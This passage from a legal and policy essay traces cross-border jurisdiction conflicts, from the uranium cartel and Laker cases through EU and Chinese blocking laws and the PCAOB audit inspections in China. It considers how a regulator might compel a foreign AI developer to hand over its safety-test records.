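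According to the Seventh Circuit's *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation* (1980), RTZ told its subsidiaries' employees to send as much money as possible from American bank accounts to Canada within hours of receiving the order in London. Atlas Alloys, a metals business, sent about $3.2 million to its Canadian parent. It also wrote its parent hundreds of cheques for slightly less than $10,000. By spring it had written 481 cheques, totalling $3.9 million. The judge then required court approval for transfers of any size.

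The appeals court upheld these restrictions in February 1980. Australia, Britain, Canada and South Africa had all filed briefs disputing American jurisdiction, and Britain argued that *Timberlane* had undermined the old *Alcoa* test. The judges disagreed, because Westinghouse had alleged a conspiracy to affect the American market, with meetings in Illinois as well as abroad, and nobody claimed that the governments had ordered it. They also declined to send the case back for the lower court to weigh foreign interests, since the companies had refused to appear and give evidence about them. They were shocked that the governments had "subserviently presented" the companies' case.

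The rebuke seems unfair to the governments, which had their own interests to defend. The companies had less to complain about, because they wanted an American court to consider their objections without accepting its authority to reject them. They did win one point, a ruling that Westinghouse could not have its damages assessed until the court had settled the liability of all 29 defendants.

Foreign secrecy laws obstructed the case but did not stop it. According to Yingling's *In re Uranium Antitrust Litigation*, ten defendants refused to produce documents held abroad because local law forbade it. The Chicago judge ordered them to produce the documents anyway. By April 1981, according to Multinational Monitor's *Westinghouse Suit* (1981), 24 of the 29 defendants had settled or left the case, and the only foreign company still in it was Queensland Mines of Australia. The British or Canadian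 government could keep a company's files out of an American courtroom, but it could do much less to protect assets in the United States, such as a mine in Utah or a bank account.

### Britain's four powers

The UK's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* became law five weeks after the Seventh Circuit's ruling. It protects British ministers and companies in four main ways.

If a foreign state regulates international trade in a way that threatens British trading interests, a British minister may require businesses in the United Kingdom to report the demands they receive and may order them not to comply. The power covers only what the businesses do outside the foreign state's territory. A business that knowingly disobeys the minister commits an offence and faces a fine, which is unlimited in the higher criminal courts.

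Ministers can also forbid anyone in the United Kingdom to give a foreign court or authority commercial documents that are outside the foreign country's territory. The grounds include harm to sovereignty, security or foreign relations, the absence of foreign proceedings, and a request that is too general. The last two had troubled the Lords in the RTZ case. If the request comes through letters rogatory, a minister can sign a certificate that it infringes British sovereignty, and the courts must accept this as conclusive.

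British courts may not enforce foreign judgments for multiple damages, such as the triple damages awarded under American antitrust law. The ban covers the whole award, so if Westinghouse had won $6 billion, it could not have used the British courts to collect even the $2 billion that represented its actual loss.

The last power, the clawback, lets a defendant recover money at home after paying abroad. Suppose an American court finds that a British company caused a loss of $10 million and awards the plaintiff $30 million. The plaintiff collects $12 million from the company's American accounts. Compensation made up a third of the award, so under the Act a third of what the company paid, $4 million, counts as compensation. The company can sue in Britain for the other $8 million, which would leave the plaintiff with $4 million for a $10 million loss.

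The Department of Trade explained the clawback in its *Notes on Clauses* as a way to prevent unjust enrichment at the expense of British companies. A British court may hear the claim even if the American plaintiff has never been to Britain and sued in the United States over a loss suffered there. The Act does not allow the claim if the company's main place of business is in the foreign country, or if the dispute is solely about business there. Companies seem to have used the clawback very rarely, perhaps because the plaintiff must have assets in Britain for them to seize.

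The power over evidence matters most for AI because it covers the records of any business and is not limited to competition matters. A minister could forbid a laboratory in London to send its safety-test results to a foreign regulator. One ground for such a ban is that no proceedings have begun, and that ground would apply to a routine inspection. The sections on judgments would be less useful to the laboratory, since an ordinary regulatory fine is not an award of multiple damages.

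### Laker: opposite orders from two capitals

Sir Freddie Laker's airline began selling cheap, no-frills flights between London and New York in 1977. At its height it carried one in seven air passengers between Britain and the United States, but it collapsed in February 1982. That November its liquidator filed suit in Washington against other airlines, alleging that they had agreed to charge fares below cost and had pressed lenders to abandon a rescue. The liquidator claimed $350 million, trebled to $1.05 billion.

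British Airways, British Caledonian, Lufthansa and Swissair asked the High Court in London to stop Laker from suing them in America. Judge Greene in Washington feared that the other defendants would do the same and leave no case to try. On 24 January 1983 he barred the American defendants from going to the English courts, and he soon extended the ban to the Dutch airline KLM and the Belgian airline Sabena. On 2 March Mr Justice Parker in London ordered Laker to take no further steps in its American case against the two British airlines, a protection that Greene's ban prevented KLM and Sabena from seeking.

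In May, Parker decided that the British airlines had no right to a permanent injunction. The British government then used the 1980 Act to order businesses in the United Kingdom not to comply with American antitrust measures concerning British airlines' transatlantic services, and not to give the American court or a grand jury any documents held in Britain. In July the Court of Appeal concluded that these orders had made the American case "wholly untriable" and told Laker to drop the claims against the British airlines.

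On appeal in the United States, the D.C. Circuit (1984) took the opposite view. It upheld Greene's injunction as purely defensive because it only allowed an existing case to continue, whereas the English proceedings had no purpose except to end that case. The court also noted that the British government had told every airline doing business in England to disobey an American court before any court had found wrongdoing. The judges thought that if American antitrust jurisdiction was arrogant, this instruction was too. The airlines could answer that the American procedure was itself a punishment, because even a defendant that won would have to pay for a huge search of its files and could not recover most of the cost.

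The House of Lords ended the conflict in July 1984 by siding with Laker in *British Airways Board v Laker Airways Ltd*. Lord Diplock pointed out that Laker had no claim under English law, so only an American court could judge the merits. An English injunction would have decided the case against Laker without a trial. The airlines had also accepted American law by flying to America.

Diplock read the government's orders narrowly. They could bar British Airways from obeying a pre-trial demand for documents, but not from paying a final US judgment, because the clawback depends on companies being able to pay such judgments lawfully. If the airlines had paid the full $1.05 billion, they could have sued Laker in Britain for $700 million of it.

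President Reagan ended the American criminal investigation in November 1984, and the airlines settled with Laker the following year. No rule of international law had determined which country's courts should give way.

### Europe's statute and the Iran sanctions

In 1996 Congress passed laws to penalise foreign companies for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. The European Union responded in November with a blocking statute that lists the American laws in an annex. European companies may not comply with a listed law, though they can ask the European Commission for permission if refusing would seriously harm their interests. They must tell the Commission within thirty days if a listed law affects their interests. European courts may not enforce foreign judgments based on a listed law. Companies can sue to recover losses caused by someone applying a listed law, so the EU's clawback is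 broader than Britain's.

The statute was rarely needed at first, because successive presidents suspended the most contentious part of the Cuba law. Its best-known early use was in Austria, where the bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cubans in 2007, before its sale to an American investment fund. The Austrian government began proceedings, the bank obtained an exemption from the American authorities, and the Cubans got their accounts back.

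Iran was a much harder test. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and began restoring sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which threaten companies outside the United States with losing American business if they deal with Iran. The EU added the relevant US laws to its annex in August.

Companies mostly obeyed Washington. The French oil company Total left a large Iranian gas project, and Siemens, Daimler and the shipping company Maersk cut back or stopped business there. Trade in goods between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019. Some of that fall came from damage to Iran's economy and from banks refusing to handle payments, so the figures do not measure obedience exactly. Companies also seldom admitted to obeying, since an admission could be evidence of an offence. But it is hard to find a large European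 company that expanded its Iranian business because Brussels promised to protect it.

The difference in penalties explains much of why companies obeyed American sanctions despite the blocking statute. Germany's maximum fine for breaking the statute was €500,000. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay American authorities almost $9 billion for sanctions violations, and exclusion from the dollar system would have been worse. France, Germany and Britain created a company, INSTEX, to arrange trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

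The Court of Justice considered the statute in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*, decided in December 2021. Bank Melli's Hamburg branch bought telephone and internet services from Telekom Deutschland, whose parent earned about half its turnover in the United States. In November 2018, days after the United States put the bank on its sanctions list, Telekom ended the contracts without giving a reason.

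The court held that European companies must not comply with the listed laws even if no American official has told them to. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests that it was following American sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. If Telekom could not prove this, a German court could reinstate the contract unless doing so would harm Telekom disproportionately. In assessing that harm, the German court could consider whether Telekom had asked the Commission for permission to comply with the sanctions.

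The decision made the statute easier to use in a private lawsuit, since a customer cannot easily prove what a supplier was thinking. But the exception for disproportionate cost most helps the companies with the most to lose in America, which are also the most tempted to obey American law. An AI company facing conflicting demands from its home state and a large foreign market would make much the same calculation.

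### China's growing set of countermeasures

China issued its own blocking rules in January 2021. Paul Hastings' *China expands legal toolkit to counter foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains that they cover foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with third countries, so they mainly counter secondary sanctions. They would be poorly suited to blocking a foreign AI regulator's demand for documents about a model sold in the regulator's own market, because that demand does not concern a third country.

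The National People's Congress' Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (*中华人民共和国反外国制裁法*, 2021) followed in June 2021. It lets the government list people and organisations that help to draft, decide on or carry out discriminatory measures against China, and extend penalties to a listed person's spouse and close relatives. 中川 (2026), in *外国制裁に対する中国のカウンターアクション*, counted 153 organisations and individuals that China listed between December 2022 and June 2026, although it later suspended or removed some of them.

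The law also allows private lawsuits. Because of American export controls, Ocean Network Express, a Singapore-based shipping company, refused to carry goods made by the Chinese surveillance company Hikvision. Morrison Foerster's *China’s Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) reports that a Shanghai court awarded damages to Hikvision's Hong Kong subsidiary. The court applied the Chinese law even though both parties to the contract came from outside mainland China and had chosen Singapore law.

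In April 2026 the State Council, China's central government, published a broader measure, Decree 835 on improper extraterritorial jurisdiction. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains it article by article. The responsible department, in practice the Ministry of Justice, decides whether a foreign measure is improper, partly by considering whether the foreign state has an appropriate connection with the conduct. If it finds a measure improper, nobody may carry it out or help to do so. Victims can sue those who do, and the government can fine offenders, bar them from public contracts, restrict their trade and data transfers, and stop them from leaving the country.

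Decree 835 also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote a condemned measure or take part in applying it. The government can freeze their assets in China, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them or give them data. Britain's Act is mainly a threat to companies that obey a foreign authority, but China can also threaten the consultants who assist that authority and perhaps, if the decree is read literally, the authority's officials.

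On 2 May the Ministry of Commerce used the older blocking rules of 2021 to forbid Chinese companies and citizens to comply with American sanctions on five refiners accused of buying Iranian oil. According to *从制度到实践* (解, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), this was the ministry's first order under those rules.

The orders under Decree 835 are closer to what an AI developer would face, because they concern investigations. In May 2026 the European Commission opened an inquiry into whether Chinese subsidies would distort the European market in the Chinese retailer JD.com's $2.5 billion bid for the German electronics chain Ceconomy. On 19 August China's justice ministry ordered everyone not to assist the inquiry. The ministry's reason was that the Commission had demanded extensive and unnecessary information located in China, according to *China counters EU extraterritorial overreach in JD.com probe* (2026),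 in the state newspaper Global Times. China Economic Review's *China orders entities not to assist EU’s JD.com probe* (2026) reports that this was the second use of the decree.

CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) notes that Decree 835 expressly affirms China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction for the first time. Beijing claims authority over conduct abroad that has an appropriate connection with China, so its dispute with Brussels is about which connections are sufficient, not about extraterritorial law as such.

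On 30 November 2026 American agencies warned companies about the wider group of measures, six State Council decrees on subjects including supply chains, travel and chip designs. "China will claim that these are routine measures; they are not," the agencies wrote, as quoted in Stan's *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (2026). China's commerce ministry rejected the warning the next day, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn China Decrees Raise Legal Risks for American Firms* (2026).

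### A regulator asks a Chinese developer for its documents

Suppose a developer in Chengdu sells chatbot subscriptions abroad. A foreign AI regulator suspects that the model gives useful help with biological weapons and demands the company's documentation under threat of a fine.

The main obstacle is Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. It forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without approval from the competent Chinese authority. The law defines data as any recorded information, so the article covers harmless files as well as sensitive ones. The law does not define "law enforcement body", but Chinese lawyers use the term for administrative agencies as well as police, and a cautious company would assume it includes a regulator that can impose fines.

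| What the regulator wants | What the company may do |
|---|---|
| A technical report already on its website | Point to the public copy |
| Design notes and safety-test results stored in China | Hand them over only with approval |
| Copies of those notes already held by a subsidiary in Dublin | Probably hand them over, if the company exported them lawfully |
| Users' conversations stored in China | Hand them over only with approval, which China's privacy law also requires |
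| The model's weights, stored in China | Seek approval and possibly an export licence as well |

If the company sends the test results without asking, it risks a fine of up to one million yuan. If serious consequences follow, the maximum rises to five million yuan and the authorities can close the business. Managers face fines too. Results that suggest a model could help make weapons are the sort of material that officials might also classify as important data or a state secret, which are subject to stricter rules.

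Beijing might still approve the request if it finds it reasonable and wants the company to keep its foreign customers. Or the justice ministry might treat it like the JD.com inquiry and forbid all assistance, in which case handing over even the copies in Dublin would be dangerous for anyone with family, property or business in China. The developer may not know in advance what Chinese officials will decide.

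The foreign regulator does not have to accept a Chinese prohibition as an excuse. In 2024 Commission inspectors wanted employees' emails from two European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. Some of the emails were on servers in China. The companies asked the EU's General Court to suspend the inspection. According to *中国首个禁令针对欧盟《外国补贴条例》*, a note by the law firm 翰宇国际律师事务所, the court's president refused and considered that the qualified effects test justified such demands. The remarks on Chinese law were not essential to the decision, because the application failed on other grounds. An American court might be more sympathetic if the developer could show that Chinese law compelled its refusal, as the vitamin C sellers did.

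The regulator therefore doesn't get the test results, but it can fine the Dublin subsidiary, bar the company from selling subscriptions, and test the model from outside by asking it questions. If the company cares enough about the market, it may press Beijing for permission to release them. Chinese companies listed in New York had reason to do the same when American inspectors wanted their audit papers.

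### Laws made without a vote

These disputes reflect an objection of principle, that people should not have to live under laws they had no part in making. The engineers in Chengdu and their customers in Brazil cannot vote in European elections, yet a European rule about training could change the model they both use. International law recognises the right of peoples to self-determination, and on this view a state violates that right when it imposes its rules on foreigners abroad without their people's consent. Colonial powers ruled in this way, which gives the objection more force.

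The objection is to laws that govern how foreigners behave in their own country. It still allows a state to regulate its own citizens abroad, because they have a say in its laws, and to apply standards that the other country's people have accepted, for example by treaty. A state can also decide what companies may sell in its own territory.

Defenders of the effects doctrine reply that the people harmed had no say either. Consumers in Chicago had no vote on whether producers in Canada and Australia formed a uranium cartel, and a hospital's patients have no say in how an overseas laboratory trains a model that someone uses to attack the hospital. The D.C. Circuit made this point in *Laker* with the image of a "one-way glass" that lets harm into a state but keeps the state's laws from reaching out. If self-determination means that a people may govern its own affairs, it must include some power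 to respond to injuries from outside.

The reply justifies a response to the harm, but it doesn't show that the injured state may choose any response it likes. An order to block certain answers for users in the state's territory doesn't affect service elsewhere, but an order to retrain the model would affect users in Brazil who had neither harmed anyone nor agreed to the change. Retraining may be the only effective response, particularly if the danger lies in the weights and the developer plans to publish them. But the state would then be deciding for people in many other countries, and it needs a stronger justification than the effects on its own people.

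The comparison with empire also fits AI less well than it fits American antitrust law. Most states affected by frontier models have no frontier developer, so a small country may be trying to regulate a company from a superpower. The small country's people would have had no vote on how the model was developed, and its government would have little chance of imposing anything on the superpower in return.

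## Securities law: Morrison and the inspection of Chinese auditors

American courts once used an effects test, much like the one in antitrust law, to decide which foreign securities fraud cases they could hear. In 2010 the Supreme Court replaced it with a simpler test of whether the investor had bought or sold in the United States. Ten years later Congress threatened to bar Chinese companies from American stock exchanges, and the threat secured access to audit files that American subpoenas had mostly failed to obtain. An AI regulator could borrow either the transaction test or the threat of exclusion from the market.

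The main antifraud rule, section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, forbids deception in connection with the purchase or sale of a security. Congress did not say whether the rule covered cross-border frauds. From the late 1960s the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose territory includes Wall Street, worked out an answer case by case.

### Conduct and effects

In *Schoenbaum* (1968), insiders had allegedly arranged for a Canadian oil company to sell some of its own shares too cheaply. The sale took place in Canada, but it reduced the value of other shares in the company that traded on the American Stock Exchange. The Second Circuit held that this effect was enough for American securities law to apply. In *Leasco* (1972), it held that conduct in the United States could also be enough. An American company complained that the publisher Robert Maxwell had tricked it into buying shares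 in London. No American exchange listed those shares, but some of the alleged deception had happened in the United States.

*Bersch* (1975) involved buyers in many countries, and the court gave them different rights depending on their nationality and where they lived. Suppose a mining company in Toronto lies about a gold find, and lawyers in New York help to draft the sales documents. A retiree in Ohio, an American teacher living in Paris and a French dentist each lose $10,000 on shares they bought in Toronto. Under *Bersch*, the retiree could sue regardless of what had happened in the United States. The teacher could sue only if important acts there had significantly contributed to the loss. The dentist could sue only if acts there had directly caused the loss, and a judge might reject the lawyers' work as mere preparation.

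The judges conceded in *Bersch* that they could not point to any statutory language that compelled their conclusions. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. National Australia Bank Ltd* (2010) describes what followed. Some judges wanted an additional factor before applying American law, even when a plaintiff had met the conduct test. Others merged the two tests. Appeals courts elsewhere adopted the general approach but developed their own versions of it. In 1980 the Second Circuit acknowledged that a factor it had considered significant in one case might not decide the next, which made it hard for a company to tell whether American law applied to it.

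### One question instead of two tests

In 1998, National Australia Bank bought HomeSide Lending, a Florida company that collected mortgage payments for a fee. The bank wrote down HomeSide's assets by $450 million in July 2001 and by another $1.75 billion that September, and its share price slumped. Investors alleged that HomeSide's managers had manipulated the company's financial models to underestimate how many borrowers would repay early, which made the business look more valuable than it was.

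The alleged fraud therefore began in Florida, but the remaining plaintiffs were Australians who had bought the bank's shares abroad. Robert Morrison, the American investor for whom the case is named, was no longer a party because he had failed to allege damages.

All eight justices who took part ruled against the Australians. Justice Scalia, writing for five of them, relied on the presumption that Congress makes law for the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise, and he found no such indication in section 10(b). The Florida conduct did not change the result, because he thought Congress was concerned with purchases and sales in the United States, not with where a deception originated. Section 10(b) would cover securities listed on an American exchange, and other securities only if someone bought or sold them in the United States. In the Toronto example, the retiree, the teacher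 and the dentist would all now lose, though all three could sue if they had bought the same shares on a New York exchange.

Scalia also mentioned the objections of Australia, Britain and France, which had told the Court that American lawsuits about foreign share purchases interfered with their own regulation. Countries disagree about what counts as fraud, what companies must disclose and whether thousands of investors may sue together. A test based on the place of the transaction lets each government regulate its own market.

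Justice Stevens agreed that the case had "Australia written all over it", but wanted to keep the old tests. He imagined executives in New York who carry out a huge deception there and ruin an American who bought the company's shares on a foreign exchange. The victim has no claim under section 10(b), even though both the fraud and the victim are American, and this is a real drawback of the rule. In his second example, the executives knock on doors in Manhattan and persuade a retiree to put her life savings into the same shares. This example is less persuasive, because a court might well treat the purchase as American if the retiree signs a binding contract in her own living room.

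### What Congress put back

Congress partly reversed *Morrison* within a month. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bring antifraud cases over conduct in the United States that forms a significant step in a fraud, even if every investor is foreign. They may also bring cases over conduct abroad that has a "foreseeable substantial effect" in the United States. *Morrison* still binds private investors.

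The drafting was clumsy. The Supreme Court had just explained that the reach of section 10(b) depends on what the statute prohibits, which is separate from a court's power to hear a case. As Cleary Gottlieb's *Tenth Circuit Affirms Ruling Allowing SEC to Bring Securities Fraud Claims* points out, Congress then wrote a provision about that power. Read literally, it let judges hear cases about foreign conduct that the statute still did not forbid.

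The first appeals court to deal with this problem did so in *SEC v. Scoville* (2019), a case about a business called Traffic Monsoon. According to Judge Ebel's opinion, Charles Scoville ran it from his apartment in Utah and was its only employee. For $50, a customer bought an "Adpack", which included visits to the customer's website and a share of the company's revenue, up to $55. To qualify for the payments, customers spent about four minutes a day clicking on one another's advertisements. Adpacks made up more than 98 per cent of sales, so the money for earlier buyers came almost entirely from later ones, and the SEC called it a Ponzi scheme. Customers put $173 million of new money into Adpacks in under two years. Nine in ten purchases came from people outside the United States, and Adpacks were especially popular in poorer countries such as Bangladesh, Venezuela and Morocco.

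In *Sec. and Exch. Comm'n v. Scoville*, the Tenth Circuit rejected Scoville's argument that American law did not cover those foreign sales. The court concluded that Congress had plainly meant to restore the conduct and effects tests in cases brought by the government, despite any defects in the wording. Scoville's conduct was sufficient because he had created and run the scheme in Utah, on servers in the United States. One concurring judge doubted that the sales were foreign in the first place.

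The ruling is of limited use against a foreign AI developer because the developer's conduct takes place abroad. A regulator would need the other part of the provision, which covers effects, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Tenth Circuit Extends SEC's Geographic Reach. Just How Far Is Uncertain* (2019) notes that the judges left that part open.

### Where a sale happens

*Morrison* was clear about shares traded on a stock exchange but less clear about other transactions. Reed's *But I'm an American!* describes considerable controversy over what the new test meant. In 2012 the Second Circuit held that a private securities trade is domestic if the buyer or seller becomes irrevocably bound in the United States, or if ownership passes there.

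Two years later the same court decided that even an American transaction might not be enough for American securities law to apply. Hedge funds had used private contracts to bet against Volkswagen's share price. They lost heavily in 2008 when Porsche, which had allegedly denied planning to take over Volkswagen, revealed how many Volkswagen shares it controlled. The funds sued Porsche, which had no part in the contracts. The court assumed that the funds had made the contracts in the United States, but dismissed the claims as predominantly foreign. The First and Ninth Circuits have rejected that extra requirement, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog.

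The Ninth Circuit's 2018 case concerned Toshiba. American banks had issued receipts representing the Japanese company's shares, and investors bought them in the United States, apparently without Toshiba arranging any of this. The court held that *Morrison* did not protect Toshiba merely because it had stayed out of these trades, but the investors still had to connect its alleged accounting fraud with their purchases. A developer that publishes a model's weights is in a similar position when a company it has never heard of builds the model into a product and sells it abroad. Under the Ninth Circuit's approach, the sale could bring the developer within the law, though the plaintiff would have to show what the developer did wrong in connection with it. Under the Second Circuit's approach, the developer could reply that the matter was essentially foreign.

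Crypto-assets made the problem harder because some exchanges claim to have no home country. Investors in the United States bought digital tokens on Binance's international exchange, lost money, and sued Binance for selling unregistered securities. Binance said that it had no headquarters in any country. In March 2024 the Second Circuit let the suit proceed because the investors had plausibly alleged that Binance matched their orders on Amazon servers in the United States, and that they had bound themselves to the trades when they sent the orders from their homes there. The Supreme Court declined to hear Binance's appeal in January 2025.

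The Binance court's reasoning about servers would help a state claim jurisdiction over a foreign developer that runs its model in a data centre there. But the court relied on the servers partly because Binance had refused to say where else its exchange might be. A developer can also move its computing to another country much more easily than it can move its customers, so an AI law would do better to base jurisdiction on where the customer is.

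### An effect or a sale

A legislature that wants to regulate foreign AI developers can therefore make its law apply either when a model causes harm in the country or when someone supplies the model to a customer there.

Sales are a more predictable basis for jurisdiction than effects. A developer usually knows which countries it sells to, or can find out from billing addresses, and it can avoid a country's law by leaving the market. It cannot know in advance where a stranger will use its model in an attack. Regulators can also prove a sale with an invoice, whereas proving an effect may take years of expert evidence. Foreign governments also have less reason to object to jurisdiction based on sales.

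A law that depends on a local sale is difficult to apply to AI because the victims may never have bought anything. An investor who buys shares in Sydney has chosen the Australian market and, in a sense, Australian law, but the patients of a hospital attacked with a foreign model have made no such choice. Such a law would not cover a developer that sold access only in a third country, and it would need careful wording to cover chatbots and weights that people get for free. An effects test covers all these cases, but it brings the uncertainties about directness and foreseeability that antitrust courts have struggled with.

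The American arrangement is a sensible compromise. Private investors must show an American transaction, while the government can also rely on conduct or effects. Stevens thought government cases threaten foreign relations less than private ones do, and officials at least have to consider what another government will do in return. A country could copy this by applying routine duties such as safety testing to AI models sold there, and letting only its regulator act against a foreign developer on the basis of effects within the country.

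In the United States, Congress would have to state the second part explicitly in the statute. The Transnational Litigation Blog explains that in *Abitron* (2023), a trademark case, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a statute silent about its reach applies only if the relevant conduct happens in the United States. An American AI law that said nothing about foreign developers would probably not cover a model trained abroad and used by a criminal abroad, no matter how much damage it did in the United States.

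### The audit papers

Either trigger determines only whether the law applies. A regulator also needs access to the company's records, and American audit inspectors spent most of two decades trying to inspect records in China.

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. An accounting firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board and accept its inspections, even if the firm is abroad. The inspectors mostly read working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked. The papers show, for example, whether anyone counted the inventory in the warehouse or asked the bank to confirm the company's balance.

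Chinese officials objected that foreign inspections would infringe China's sovereignty and that audit papers might contain state secrets. Rules from 2009 required the papers to stay in the country, and since March 2020 Chinese securities law has forbidden people to give them to foreign regulators without approval. The PCAOB complained that Chinese authorities insisted on a cooperation agreement before granting any access, then took positions that prevented the two sides from completing or fully carrying out such agreements. Mondaq's *PCAOB designates China and Hong Kong unavailable for audit investigations* reports that by 2021 the board had never fully inspected a firm in mainland China.

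In 2011 the SEC subpoenaed Deloitte's Shanghai firm for papers about Longtop, a Chinese software company listed in New York whose bank balances had turned out to be false. The firm refused because of Chinese law. In January 2014 an SEC judge ordered a six-month suspension barring the Chinese members of the four largest accounting networks from auditing American-listed companies, but it never took effect. By the time the firms settled in February 2015, for $500,000 each, China's securities regulator had begun to pass some papers to the SEC. The subpoenas had some effect, but the SEC got documents slowly, one case at a time, through a Chinese agency, whereas the PCAOB wanted to choose files for itself.

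### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had fabricated about $310 million in sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms* sets out the Act's stages. First the PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from fully inspecting audit firms. If so, the SEC identifies the listed companies that use those firms. A company identified for three consecutive years faces a ban on trading in its shares anywhere in the United States, on or off an exchange. In December 2022 Congress shortened the period to two years.

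The board made its finding about China and Hong Kong in December 2021, naming 35 audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong. The SEC later identified more than 170 companies that used them.

On 26 August 2022 the board signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Its chair, Erica Williams, said the agreement promised access to working papers and staff "with no loopholes and no exceptions" (quoted in Brasseur 2022, *'A step in the process'*). The Chinese regulator was more guarded, saying that the papers would pass through the Chinese side and that Chinese officials would take part in the interviews.

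Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. Their departure may have made it easier for Beijing to agree, since their files were probably among those it least wanted foreigners to read.

### What the inspectors found

Between September and November 2022, more than thirty of the board's staff worked in Hong Kong, according to CFO Dive. They inspected KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PwC Hong Kong. TMTPost reports that the board chose both firms without consulting the Chinese government, and that inspectors could see complete working papers and take testimony from the people who had done the audits. In December the board withdrew its finding against China, and the countdown to delisting stopped.

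Inspectors found serious deficiencies in all four audits they reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong, a combined rate of 87.5 per cent. Such a deficiency means that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion, not that the company's accounts were false. Inspectors also tend to choose difficult audits, so the rate is not a reliable estimate for all of these firms' work. Still, the rate across all the firms the PCAOB inspected worldwide that year was about 40 per cent. The board considered the Chinese results consistent with first inspections in other countries.

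The PCAOB then fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million in November 2023, according to its *All International Updates*. Most of that came from PwC's firms in Hong Kong and mainland China, where more than a thousand people had shared answers to online training tests. In July 2025 the board permanently barred a Hong Kong firm, Centurion ZD, over its audit work for Luckin Coffee and two other companies, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Board Chair Presses China Inspection Access on Last Day* (2025).

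American officials are not sure that the access is still complete. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told senators that new members of the audit board would look into suspicions that China was gaming the agreement (Roland 2026, *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). That October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he met the head of the securities regulator and watched inspectors at work in Shanghai. It was the first visit to the mainland by a head of the board (Caixin 2026, *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩*). Inspections in Shanghai are an advance on 2022, when the mainland firm's papers had to be taken to Hong Kong.

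### Why the threat worked

An auditor in Shanghai that received an SEC subpoena would break Chinese law by complying and American law by refusing. Only the Chinese government could permit it to comply, and a fine on an accounting firm did the government little harm. Delisting Chinese companies would have hurt the government's own plans, because those companies relied on American investors for capital. Even after the departures, 286 Chinese companies, together worth about $1.1 trillion, were listed on American exchanges in March 2025, according to a congressional commission.

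The threat was also believable because the SEC had to ban trading once the board had made its finding for enough consecutive years. Chinese negotiators could not talk the agency into another extension. The SEC's earlier suspension of the four accounting networks was a weaker threat because the agency could settle, and it did.

Finally, the demand was modest. The board already inspected auditors in dozens of countries, and it asked China for the same access. It also told the Chinese authorities exactly what would end the threat.

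Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* quotes Williams crediting the delisting law for the breakthrough. The board has an interest in praising a law that increased its power, and Beijing had other reasons to reassure investors in 2022, when its economy was weak. But the timing supports Williams, since years of negotiation had produced no full inspection and the agreement came twenty months after the law.

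The threat of delisting works less well if the government also uses it for other purposes. In a July 2026 letter, two Republican lawmakers asked the SEC to restrict access to American markets for companies that the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies, a list that had just grown by 65 names (Ripon Advance, *Moolenaar*, 2026). There may be good reasons to exclude these companies, but if Chinese companies expect to lose their listings whatever their auditors disclose, Beijing gains less by letting inspectors in.

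### Inspecting a laboratory instead

Suppose a regulator in country B wants a foreign developer's safety-test results, but the developer's home state, country A, forbids sending them abroad, as China might in the Chengdu example. B could copy the delisting law by requiring developers that sell in B to let its inspectors choose a model, read the complete test records and interview the engineers. If A's government blocked these inspections for a fixed period, B would ban the developer's products.

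Much of the comparison between Chinese auditors and foreign AI developers holds. Outsiders cannot properly check a safety claim without the private records behind it, just as investors cannot check an audit from the published accounts. The home state can block access by citing secrecy, and the company cannot overrule it. An inspection agreement between the two governments would let the company cooperate without breaking the law at home. The EU has given itself powers to evaluate general-purpose models, but those powers do not by themselves remove a prohibition in the developer's own country.

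The PCAOB inspects auditors rather than the listed companies themselves. B could similarly require each developer to hire an independent testing firm in A, and then inspect that firm's files. The files would contain test results, transcripts and methods, but need not contain the model's weights. A's government might tolerate this more easily, because anyone who copied the weights would have the model itself, whereas old test results lose much of their value when the developer replaces the model. Inspectors could also read the most sensitive files in A without keeping copies.

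An AI developer may have less to lose than the Chinese companies did, which weakens the comparison. The Chinese companies had come to New York for American capital, and many could not easily have raised as much elsewhere. An AI developer may earn nearly all its money at home, or may publish its weights and not need customers in B. Country B may also have just one foreign developer to threaten, whereas the United States could threaten more than 170 companies at once. A group of countries that agreed to close their markets together would have a better chance, but each would be tempted to let its own businesses keep using the model.

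A ban would hurt B too. Investors who lose one Chinese share can buy thousands of others, but hospitals and software companies that depend on a particular model may have no good substitute, especially in a country with no frontier developer. The developer and its government would know this. The three-year timetable would also need to change, since the developer might replace the dangerous model several times in that period.

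Even with complete access, B's inspectors could still be unable to say whether the developer had done enough. Auditing has detailed standards, so an inspector can say that the auditor should have confirmed a bank balance and didn't. There is much less agreement about how many attempts to extract dangerous instructions a safety test needs, or what result should prevent a release.

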